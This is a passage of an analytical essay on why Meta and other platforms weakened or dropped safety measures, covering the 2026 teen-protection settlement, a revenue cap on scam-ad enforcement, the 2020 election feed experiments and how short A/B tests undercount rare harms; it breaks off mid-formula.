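Béjar and Volichenko were witnesses at the Oakland trial of a lawsuit that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought against Meta. In June the judge had refused to decide the case without a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quoted many internal documents about addiction, but held only that a jury could believe the states. The trial began on August 18, and eight days later, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

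Several of the settlement terms resemble measures that Meta's staff had proposed years earlier. The table compares the terms announced by the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026) and by Meta (2026) with the history in the districts' brief and Meta's statements.

| Protection for teenagers | Before the settlement | Under the settlement |
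|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | A researcher recommended them in 2019; default for all teenagers from late 2024 | Remain the default |
| Hidden like counts | In tests by early 2020; optional from 2021 | On by default |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | Temporary ban in 2019, lifted in 2020; Meta later blocked teenagers from using them | Ban for under-18s, which also covers extreme makeup filters |
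| Break reminders | Optional from 2021; on by default from 2024 | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Quiet hours for notifications | Staff proposed them from 2017; optional from 2023 | On by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Chronological feed | A researcher who suggested it was told that it would lower engagement | Available as an option |

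The settlement also limits teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and blocks them from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to change these limits. Direct messages are exempt. The two-hour limit will mainly affect heavy users, since internal milestones that jurors saw in Los Angeles put average daily Instagram use at 46 minutes for 2026. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

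Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over ten years whatever happens. It will pay about $5 billion more only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments, with half of that sum depending on each company. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) gives the maximum as $17.1 billion. Meta's own total of about $18 billion probably includes a separate settlement with Texas for about $1 billion, which *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reported the same day.

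If the rivals join, the restrictions on Meta also become stricter. The daily limit falls to one hour per app, the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last for ten years instead of five. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The arrangement accounts for this, and it gives the states a financial reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok.

Critics disagree about whether the terms go too far or not far enough. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that Meta must now estimate the age of every user in the participating states, including adults. The settlement limits how often the age-estimation software may mistake a minor for an adult, but not how often it may mistake an adult for a teenager. After two years, for example,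 the limit for users aged 16 and 17 is 10%. Adults who are mistaken for teenagers have to appeal.

Meta does need a better way to identify teenagers, though. According to one internal estimate, 30% to 40% of them had registered as adults, so default settings for teenagers would not apply to them.

The settlement still needed the court's approval when the parties announced it. It does not end the lawsuits by school districts, parents and individual users. In one of those lawsuits, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable earlier in 2026 for harm to a young woman and awarded her $6 million.

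### A guardrail around revenue

A guardrail metric can also protect revenue, and it may then stop a safety team from removing fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported such a limit at Meta, citing internal company documents. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of that year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

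Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. Another document estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. If Meta lost all the revenue from the advertisements it removed, the team could have removed less than 4% of them. But it could have removed more, because Meta sells advertising space by auction. When it bans a scammer, the next-highest bidder gets the space, and Meta loses only the difference in price.

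Such a limit works differently from the departing Facebook employee's formula, in which β set how much engagement the company would give up to reduce harm. Under that formula, removing a very harmful advertisement could justify a large loss. A fixed limit caps the total loss, so once the team reaches it, any further scams stay up no matter how many people they rob.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the 10% estimate was rough and included too much. The first reply matters more, because the team could exceed a projection of what its work would cost. Reuters's description of the document suggests that the figure was a limit, but the best test would be whether the team ever had to stop work when it reached 0.15%.

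Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold more for their advertisements. Meta says the higher price discourages them, and the high threshold does protect honest businesses from wrongful bans. But when a suspected scammer still wins the ad auction, Meta earns more from the advertisement than it otherwise would.

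In December 2025 Reuters reported that a special Meta team had cut the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned material from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against such advertisements, including in China.

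Users' reports did not make up for the limits on enforcement. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) cites a 2023 internal document with an estimate that Meta received about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week and ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Because these reports were about messages rather than advertisements, the revenue limit does not explain why Meta failed to act on them.

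A safety guardrail can still permit a lot of harm if it is loose. According to technical documentation that the school districts quote, a ranking change was allowed to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users in general. Twenty launches that each used the full allowance would worsen the measure by almost 5% for teenagers and 2% for users in general. Meta's own expert accepted that the rule might protect teenagers less than it should. The limit may be looser for teenagers because they are a smaller group with noisier test results, so a tighter limit would block more changes by chance.

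### Twitter, TikTok and YouTube

Before the 2020 US election, Twitter began prompting people who pressed "retweet" to add a comment. They could still leave the box empty and retweet. Twitter withdrew the prompt in December. It said that people had quoted more posts but that 45% of the additional quotes were single-word affirmations, while total sharing had fallen by 20%.

Twitter's withdrawal of the prompt looks like Facebook's withdrawal of its emergency measures, but Twitter's stated reason was that the prompt had failed to encourage thoughtful comments. The prompt probably did fail at that, though a 20% fall in sharing might have been a success for anyone who mainly wanted falsehoods to spread more slowly. Twitter kept a different prompt, which asked people whether they wanted to read an article before they retweeted it. In its first tests, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing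 the prompt.

In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company quoted internal results, which journalists at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR were able to read because the redactions were faulty. Average use had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The documents also suggested that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. TikTok said the quotations were misleading and out of context, and pointed to its other safeguards for teenagers.

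In January 2021, TikTok made accounts private by default for all users aged 13 to 15, including existing ones. Meta had rejected a private default five months earlier, and did not apply one to all its teenage users until almost four years after TikTok's change. TikTok's decision makes Meta's harder to defend, because a direct competitor with a young audience had evidently decided that it could accept the change. Regulators were watching TikTok closely at the time, which may have made its decision easier.

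The school districts make similar accusations against Snapchat and YouTube. According to KOAA, the districts claim that Snapchat put managing its reputation with parents ahead of mental health research, and that YouTube promoted age-appropriate features in public while trying to get young people to watch more. Snapchat replied that the claims misrepresent its product, which opens to a camera and has no public likes. Google called the allegations "simply not true".

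YouTube's own history is better evidence, because the company refused a change and later made it. For years it had pursued a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that executives had turned down staff proposals to limit the spread of extreme and misleading videos. One proposal was to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking the rules. YouTube replied that dealing with harmful content had been its main priority for the previous two years.

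YouTube had adopted much the same idea in January 2019, when it said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming that the earth is flat. By December, it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Both the figure and the definition of "borderline" were YouTube's own. YouTube also gave up fairly little by making the change, since it estimated that these videos made up less than 1% of what was on the site.

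## Did the abandoned measures work?

A safety measure can change what people see, what they do, and what they believe or suffer. Several measures that Facebook weakened or withdrew had reduced how much false or hostile material people saw. Studies of political beliefs found almost no change within three months. Researchers learned much less about suffering, the main concern behind Instagram's protections for teenagers and Facebook's limits on incitement.

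### Three experiments on the 2020 feed

Facebook's internal tests mostly counted what users saw and clicked. To learn what users believed, researchers had to change their feeds and also survey them. Meta and outside academics set up such a project in early 2020. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics chose the questions, and Meta could turn down a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, judged the research rigorous but complained that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

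From September 24 to December 23, 2020, the experiments changed the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested removing every reshared post. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) tested showing participants about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

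| Change to the feed | Participants | What they saw | What they did | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Fewer clicks and reactions, about 5% less time | No detectable change |
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, almost half as much uncivil content | Much less time and activity | No detectable change |
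| A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More from the other side, less uncivil language | Not the main question | No change on eight measures |

Removing reshares also left the volunteers knowing less about the news. Guess explained that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people lost more good information than bad. The volunteers also saw more uncivil posts, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. But removing reshares was a much cruder change than demoting them, which Facebook's staff had proposed.

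Some evidence suggests the narrower version would work better. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced how about a billion posts spread during the election period. Falsehoods relied on long, narrow chains of people resharing from one another, while most other popular posts went straight from a page to its followers. Demoting posts with long reshare chains should therefore catch more falsehood and less good journalism than banning all reshares, though the election experiments did not test this.

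The chronological feed removed both the reward for comments and shares and Facebook's demotions. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds on Facebook, which Platformer attributed to the loss of demotions for sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. But uncivil content fell, which suggests that engagement ranking was a source of abuse. Facebook could in principle have removed the reward and kept the demotions, which is roughly what Anna Stepanov's team had asked for in April 2020.

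Meta's Nick Clegg said the papers offered "little evidence" that the platforms' key features alone caused harmful polarization, as Klepper (2023) reported in *‘It’s not simple’*. His claim is fair for the three months of one American election that the papers covered. But the volunteers were unusual, since even those with a normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user.

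The experiments also could not test whether the ranking had changed what political parties wrote, as European parties told Facebook's researchers in 2019. A party has no reason to write differently because a few thousand volunteers have a new feed, so those volunteers still see posts written for everyone else's feeds. If engagement ranking harms politics mainly by rewarding nastier posts, an experiment on individual users will miss most of the harm.

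### Was the normal feed normal?

Each experiment compared an altered feed with the ordinary one, but Facebook's feed in late 2020 was far from ordinary. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the chronological-feed paper had not reported the emergency settings that Facebook switched on during the experiment. (They count all 63 measures as changes to the feed, although some, such as the cap on group invitations, were not.)

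They used a different dataset from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news sources, and identified untrustworthy sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. The untrustworthy sources' share of views was about 24% lower between election day and March 8, 2021, than in the rest of the year they examined. They concluded that the emergency settings might explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one.

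Guess's team found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. If the chronological feed's share is set to 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. Suppose the emergency settings lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been about 78, which is still lower than the chronological feed's, but by roughly half as much. The real correction is probably smaller, because the settings covered only part of the experiment.

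The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election falsehoods could have distorted it, and that the period they studied doesn't exactly match the experiment's. Their period also includes several weeks in December and January when Facebook had withdrawn the extra weight for news quality, so the figure averages over very different settings.

Guess and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Several of them returned to the subject in a paper with González-Bailón and other colleagues. As far as that team could tell, Facebook's ordinary ranking policies had not changed much during the election, though the emergency measures had added many ad hoc decisions. The academics had asked Meta for more details of those measures but did not get them. This makes the omission easier to understand,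 but the extra weight for news quality was itself a change to the ranking.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary ranking protects people from falsehoods. It affects the findings on attitudes less, because those came from comparing people in the same months. But the volunteers with unaltered feeds were still using a cleaner Facebook than usual, so the experiments cannot show what the same changes would do in normal times.

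### When the emergency settings came off

The best evidence on the combined effect of the emergency measures is González-Bailón and colleagues' record of reshares between July 2020 and February 2021. About 12.1 million posts had at least 100 reshares, and 114,000 of those were false according to fact-checkers' ratings. Daily views of the false posts fell from about 50 million at the start of July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. The number of these false posts grew about tenfold in early to mid-December.

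This describes what happened, without a comparison group. The decline began in July, about three months before Facebook switched on the first of the main emergency settings, so those settings can't explain all of it. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook's enforcement was already getting stricter. The December rise is harder to explain without the withdrawal, because interest in election news usually fades after an election. But the Stop the Steal campaign was also growing, supplying plenty of new falsehoods to share.

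The record isn't enough to separate the effects of individual measures. David Lazer, a co-author, said in Northeastern University's *Misinformation spread differently than most content on Facebook during the 2020 election* that "Facebook pressed many buttons", and the researchers could not tell which ones had mattered. The evidence conflicts on whether giving extra weight to news quality had much effect. González-Bailón and colleagues cite work by Bandy and Diakopoulos suggesting that its effects were minimal, while Bagchi and colleagues think it may have contributed to the 24% fall.

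Facebook had also left a large gap. It reduced the reach of pages and groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, but it had no permanent policy of doing the same to ordinary users until May 2021. Users started 89% of the widely shared false posts. Lazer compared the result to plugging one hole and having the water come out faster from another.

### Fewer falsehoods, same beliefs

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports the project's most direct test of removing untrustworthy sources. Over several months, the researchers showed volunteers about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They found no measurable effect on the attitudes and beliefs they had chosen in advance to study, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

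Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu examined the study in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Nearly 16,000 people took part, and half got the cleaner feed. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. Removing them took away about three of the 250 posts a participant viewed each day, so it is not surprising that beliefs formed over decades did not change. The control group again had the emergency settings, and a source counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had flagged it twice.

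Exposure was also uneven. About 23% of Facebook accounts received almost 80% of the material from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. Similarly, a 2024 review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues found that false and inflammatory content mainly reached a narrow fringe of people strongly motivated to look for it. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the 2026 experiment, argues in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter this material already hold firm views, which would mean that removing it will change few minds.

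A measure that doesn't change average survey scores might still prevent some harm. Suppose false posts push one user in 100,000 toward violence. That would be about 2,300 of the 231 million adult American accounts on Facebook, but an experiment with 16,000 people would probably include none of them. Average survey scores are therefore a very poor way to study riots, though they are a good way to study polarization.

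Meta can no longer run this intervention in the same form in the United States, because it ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. According to Rizoiu, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably. The user-written notes that replaced the program reduce resharing once they appear, but they usually appear after a post has gone viral.

### What demotion cost

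From 2021 Meta demoted news and politics, a much broader measure than penalizing known sources of falsehood. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations between January 2016 and February 2025. They used reactions to these posts as a stand-in for views, which outsiders could not see. To check whether people were just using Facebook less, they compared the news outlets with 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of sports leagues, shops and restaurants.

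Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. The news outlets had not cut back on posting. Low-quality outlets, which had drawn the most reactions, lost the most. Good ones also lost heavily, and all ended up at a similarly low level. The Wall Street Journal had reported that established outlets lost more views than less trusted ones under the strictest version of the policy. Both findings could be right, because Talaga and colleagues counted reactions rather than views, and over a longer period.

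Around the time Meta announced its reversal in January 2025, average reactions to a news post rose from about 630 to 1,190, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. This looks like evidence that loosening the limits helped the worst publishers, but the evidence is very early. The data end about five weeks after the announcement, and Donald Trump returned to office during those weeks. The statistical model's best estimate for the start of the rise is December 9, 2024, a month before the announcement, although the margin of error just includes the announcement date.

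Hiding good journalism may also have hurt readers. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a March 2024 experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. Its results suggest that seeing more verified news makes people better at resisting misinformation, so a policy that hides good journalism along with bad could partly defeat its own purpose.

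Mistaken demotions are harder to count. The election researchers took the fact-checkers' verdicts as given, so their results can't show how often Facebook demoted an accurate post. But a wrong verdict could affect many posts. Rizoiu notes that fact-checkers published roughly 300 American verdicts in January 2020, and that matching software applied such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Under the rules in force during the election, a page whose posts earned two "false" ratings within 90 days also lost reach for everything it posted next, including true posts.

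These penalties led to arguments over who should judge quality. Klepper reported that, of the political news sources fact-checkers had caught spreading misinformation, 97% were more popular with conservatives than with liberals. Conservative outlets may have published more falsehoods, or fact-checkers may have looked harder at them, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Bagchi and colleagues got similar results when they used ratings from another company, NewsGuard, instead. Agreement between the two raters is reassuring, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks both share the same bias.

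### Asking people what they want

A platform could avoid some of these arguments by letting users judge. Lazer told Klepper that Facebook's algorithms work by "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do". But the things people click on may not be what they want when they stop to think.

In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 Facebook users. They asked participants for their ideal mix of news sources, then showed some of them a menu of popular outlets that they could follow or unfollow with one click. Of those who got only the menu, 73% followed or unfollowed at least one page. Across the versions of the menu, people's sources became less partisan, by about half the difference between partisans and independents, and moved closer to the mix they had said they wanted.

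The menu alone did not make people's sources more reliable, because people were bad at judging reliability. The correlation between their sources' perceived reliability and NewsGuard's ratings was only 0.19, compared with 0.61 for political slant. Adding ratings to the menu made sources more reliable, but ratings alone had no detectable effect. So users can correct some of what a feed gives them, but they need someone else to judge quality.

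Braghieri and colleagues changed which pages people followed but left Facebook's ranking of posts alone. Facebook's "Bad for the World" experiments came closer to testing stated preferences against engagement, but the published summary omits whether users were happier with what they saw. That result would matter most in judging the weaker version Facebook launched.

### Which decisions probably did harm?

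The case for a measure is strongest when what it prevents is itself a harm. A teenager who receives a sexual message from a stranger has been harmed whether or not her beliefs change. Showing that a false news story did harm also requires showing what it led readers to think or do, and the election experiments found no average effect on what readers thought. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of measure that a company refused, weakened or dropped.

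| Measure | Case that losing it did harm | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts for all teenagers | Fairly strong | In 2020 Meta had a forecast of the benefit, not a test of the full change |
| Hiding like counts by default | Moderate | The benefit depends on how users said they felt |
| Emergency settings as a package | Moderate for the spread of falsehoods, weak for the Capitol riot | No comparison group |
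| Demoting long reshare chains and removing downstream MSI | Moderate for what people saw | No public test of effects on belief or violence |
| Extra weight for news quality | Weak | Researchers disagree on whether it did much |
| Penalties based on fact-checks | Strong for what people saw, weak for beliefs | Short experiments that could not detect rare harms |
| The stronger "Bad for the World" model | Weak to moderate | No published figures for the benefit or the lost sessions |
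| Demoting all news and politics | Weak | The policy also hid good journalism, and the data after its end cover only weeks |

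## Why did growth metrics keep winning?

Growth metrics kept winning partly because short tests measure lost sessions well but rare harms badly, so the loss of growth from a safety change usually looked more certain than the benefit. Staff who proposed these changes had to prove the benefit, often to people who stood to lose from them, and few could block anything themselves. But political caution, sincere views on free speech and flawed proposals also explain some defeats, and the leaked record probably makes defeats look more common than they were.

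### What a short test can detect

Suppose a platform runs an A/B test of a safety change, with one million users in each group. Without the change, users open the app an average of 5 times during the test, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) of 5. With the change, the average falls by 0.3%, to 4.985. A serious harm, such as sexual extortion, affects 1 in 10,000 users without the change, and the change reduces the number of cases from 100 to 80.

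Analysts divide each difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much two identical groups would differ by chance. They call the result z and by convention treat anything above about 2 as statistically significant.

sessions: z = 0.015 ÷ (5 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000)) ≈ 2.1

serious harm: z = 20 ÷ √(100 + 80) ≈ 1.5

All two million users provide data on sessions, but only 180 of them suffered the harm. Launch reviewers therefore see a statistically significant drop in sessions and no statistically significant effect on harm, even though sessions fell by 0.3% and harm by 20%.

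"No significant effect" does not mean no effect. These results fit anything from 46 fewer cases per million users to 6 more. A reviewer who started with no opinion should think it about 93% likely that the change prevents some harm. The company could get a clearer answer by changing the test or the way it reads the results:

| Option | Result for harm | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Four million users per group | 400 cases fall to 320, z ≈ 3.0 | Session losses of just 0.14% also become significant |
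| A test four times as long | 400 cases fall to 320, z ≈ 3.0, if the rate of harm stays the same | The launch waits, and the control group goes unprotected for longer |
| A proxy, such as a warning sign that affects 1 user in 100 and falls by 5% | 10,000 cases fall to 9,500, z ≈ 3.6 | The warning sign may be a poor guide to the serious harm |
| A decision based on best estimates | 750 sessions lost for each case prevented | Someone has to say how many sessions a case is worth |

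A platform with billions of users can easily find four million for a test, but not in every country. In a country with 10 million users, a 1% test group has 100,000, and the same harm would fall from 10 cases to 8 (z ≈ 0.5). Facebook's Big Levers plan dealt with this partly by including most of the highest-risk countries in one test, and partly by counting inflammatory posts, which are much more common than violence.

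Surveys can also supply proxies if the questions are narrow. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect how many users say they have seen nudity or been bullied. In 2020 Instagram found, based on what users said, that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. Broad questions are much less useful. An internal Facebook document called measures of users' feelings about the company "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A team can rarely show that teenagers are happier, even when it can show that fewer strangers are contacting them.

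Effects on political attitudes are also small. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes an experiment that changed the order of people's feeds and moved polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. A simple test would need about 17,000 completed surveys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

The last option in the table weighs the sessions lost against the cases prevented, instead of asking whether the result is significant. For every million users, the change loses 15,000 sessions and prevents about 20 cases, or 750 sessions per case. Reviewers may still reject it, but they would have to say that preventing one case isn't worth losing 750 visits to an app. A guardrail set in advance would also help. If the company had agreed to accept a loss of up to 1% of sessions, this change would pass, because the test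 all but rules out a loss above 0.6%. Zuckerberg set no such limit when he made removing downstream MSI conditional on there being no "material tradeoff".

### Who had to prove what

Growth changes did not face the same demand for proof. In Hendrix's interview, Jeff Horwitz says a data scientist on Facebook's team for new friendships found that half of all friending activity came from people sending more than 100 requests a day. Horwitz thought this was obviously spam, but he says the data scientist's colleagues asked for proof that it was a problem and suggested that people in developing countries might have a different idea of friendship. The team had been building tools that encouraged heavy senders to send even more, and apparently nobody had asked for proof that those tools were harmless.

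Until late 2019, Facebook also ran its growth experiments without a working check on hate speech. A growth change could therefore pass by showing a gain, while a safety change had to show both a benefit and acceptable drawbacks.

Frances Haugen made a broader version of this complaint in the UK Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). She said the public had to prove Facebook dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove its medicine safe. The comparison is only partly fair, since Facebook runs too many experiments at once to hold a clinical trial for each. It works better for a few large decisions, such as the default settings for children.

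Haugen also thought that executives feared a shareholder lawsuit if they gave up provable short-term growth for a long-term benefit they could not prove, though she admitted she did not know. The legal fear is probably a weak explanation, because American courts usually give directors wide latitude in business decisions, and Zuckerberg's control of the votes kept unhappy shareholders from replacing him. But her point that the benefit is harder to prove still holds, because the loss appears within two weeks and the benefit may take years.

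Prevention is hard to get credit for. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, found governments using fake accounts to manipulate their own citizens. The notes to her interview in Center for Humane Technology's *A Facebook Whistleblower* point out that fires a company has put out are much easier to count than fires it has prevented. Horwitz says Facebook's engineers made the same complaint in internal notes, writing that the way to get ahead was to be an "arsonist fireman", who builds something that catches fire and then gets credit for putting it out.

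### How small losses add up

Haugen told the UK Parliament that Facebook had many safety options that would each "sliver off" half a percent or one percent of growth, and that the company was unwilling to accept those losses. She estimated, for example, that limiting reshare chains to two steps would reduce growth by 1%. Her figures came from memory, but losses of that size are plausible and easy to underestimate.

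Suppose a growth team aims to raise sessions by 3% in a year. The safety change from the invented test would reduce them by 0.3%, so ten such changes would cancel out the team's gains for the year. Because the team's results wouldn't include the harm prevented, a sensible manager would resist every change, even those they think are good for users. Meta's reported limit on the total revenue it could lose to advertising enforcement followed similar reasoning.

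The benefits add up as well. If each of the ten changes removed a fifth of the remaining harm, together they would cut it from 100 cases per million users to about 11. Real changes overlap, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but a test of all ten together would still detect it easily. Ten separate tests might each show a significant loss in growth metrics and no significant reduction in harm. Reviewing changes one at a time therefore favors the growth team, even if everyone involved is honest.

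Sahar Massachi, the former civic integrity worker who co-founded the Integrity Institute, thinks the trouble starts earlier. Massachi compares a platform to a climber who always steps uphill. Engineers adjust a setting, check whether growth rises and keep the change if it does. After years of this, most settings are close to the best values for growth, so almost any further change lowers it. Safety changes therefore usually reduce growth, and other teams can easily regain it by moving the settings back. This helps explain how Facebook's growth work came to cancel out its integrity work in 2019.

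Haugen told senators, in the hearing transcribed by Rev (2021), that Facebook's growth and safety sides did not regularly share what they knew. She gave Parliament the example of one group of staff who had found that the number of daily sessions indicated a person's risk of "problematic use", the company's term for something like addiction. Another group had found that people with more daily sessions were more likely to still be using Facebook three months later, and concluded that it should find ways to increase sessions.

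A metric is also hard to replace once a company has organized itself around it. Haugen pointed out that a thousand people might have spent six months trying to raise a metric before anyone learned that it was doing harm. Changing it would waste their work and might cost them their bonuses.

However, the hill in Massachi's analogy may not represent what the company wants to maximize. Engineers who test each change for two weeks will find the settings that perform best over two weeks. If safer settings keep people on the platform for years, the growth team is resisting changes that would eventually help it.

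### Do the losses last?

A long-term holdout, a group of users who go without new features for months or years, can reveal lasting effects that short tests can miss. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* notes that short tests can miss these effects because people can take a while to adjust their behavior. The paper used a Facebook holdout group to study the effects of advertising over nine years.

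In Facebook's holdout without many of the quality terms, users were more active at first but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues put the early gain at about 0.4% more posts viewed after one month, so people reviewing the launch at that point would have seen that the quality terms slightly reduced activity.

Other losses do last. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were still seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else. When Facebook tried a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended, so a short test can also understate a loss. Whether a loss lasts may depend on what the change removed. The quality terms that mattered most in Facebook's holdout dealt with clickbait and sites full of ads, which tend to annoy people once they have clicked. There is less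 reason to expect a cap on group invitations to win users back.

A holdout also can't measure the long-term effect of a safety change that the company never launched. If a change fails its two-week test, the company never learns whether the loss would have disappeared by the third month.

Holdouts, like the 2020 election experiments, also miss how ranking changes what people post, because people still write for everyone else's feeds. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, squidgetx (2023), a former social media employee, recalls an internal report that claimed to prove the value of ranking by switching it off for a few users for a few weeks. Those users engaged less and scrolled past more posts, but creators had spent years posting large amounts of material on the assumption that ranking would pick out the best of it. Running such a test for several years would not fix this, because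 creators would still be posting for ranked feeds.

Meta now also runs what it calls integrity holdouts, which are much shorter. It delays enforcement for up to seven days on a small sample of rule-breaking posts, excluding severe violations such as child exploitation, and measures the difference. This can show how much exposure enforcement prevents, but a week is too short to show whether people who see fewer bad posts stay longer.

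### Advice, expiry dates and a single judge

In the dispute over teenagers' accounts, the company had forecast both the benefits and the drawbacks of the launch, and five departments recommended it, but they could only advise. Better measurement would not have been enough, because staff who can only advise have to persuade someone who may have a growth target or many other things to do.

Zhang's experience shows how this can happen without any opposition. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes her saying that essentially everyone agreed the fake accounts run for the president of Honduras were bad, "but people couldn't agree on whose job it was". By Zhang's account, Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, even though she had briefed Guy Rosen personally. Whether Facebook acted on a case seemed to depend on how much noise she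 made. Facebook did not dispute her facts but disagreed with her view of its priorities, and said it had taken down more than 150 such networks.

The emergency measures of 2020 gave way partly because the settings that favored growth were the default. Haugen gave the UK Parliament the example of live video, which could be boosted 600 times or 60 times. The higher figure helped the product grow, but the company considered it too risky for an election. When the emergency ended, nobody had to argue for going back to 600, because it was already the normal setting.

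Disputes that staff could not settle went to Mark Zuckerberg. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director, testified in August 2026 that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver well-being and safety features. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports him as saying that only Zuckerberg could have changed this. Haugen thought that good news reached the top more easily than bad, and that the company promoted people who met their goals over people who asked questions about safety.

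When one person makes the decision, his own experience also affects it. In the spring of 2020, when other staff were becoming alarmed about Facebook groups, Zuckerberg worried that the company was removing too many of them. According to Horwitz, someone had taken down a group that Zuckerberg belonged to. He was right that wrongful removals matter, but he may have given one mistake he saw himself more weight than thousands of cases he saw only as figures.

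Concentrated power does not have to favor growth. Zuckerberg could overrule a metric more easily than anyone else, and he did so when he gave news quality more weight after the 2020 election. Competition may help explain why he didn't do this more often. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial*, Béjar told jurors in New Mexico that the company focused more on growth after 2019 because of its rivalry with TikTok. Much else had changed in the meantime, so his comparison can't isolate TikTok's effect.

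### Weak proposals, politics and free speech

Some of the proposals had real faults. The departing Facebook employee thought that downstream demotion was one of them. He wrote the ranking formula roughly as follows:

score = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

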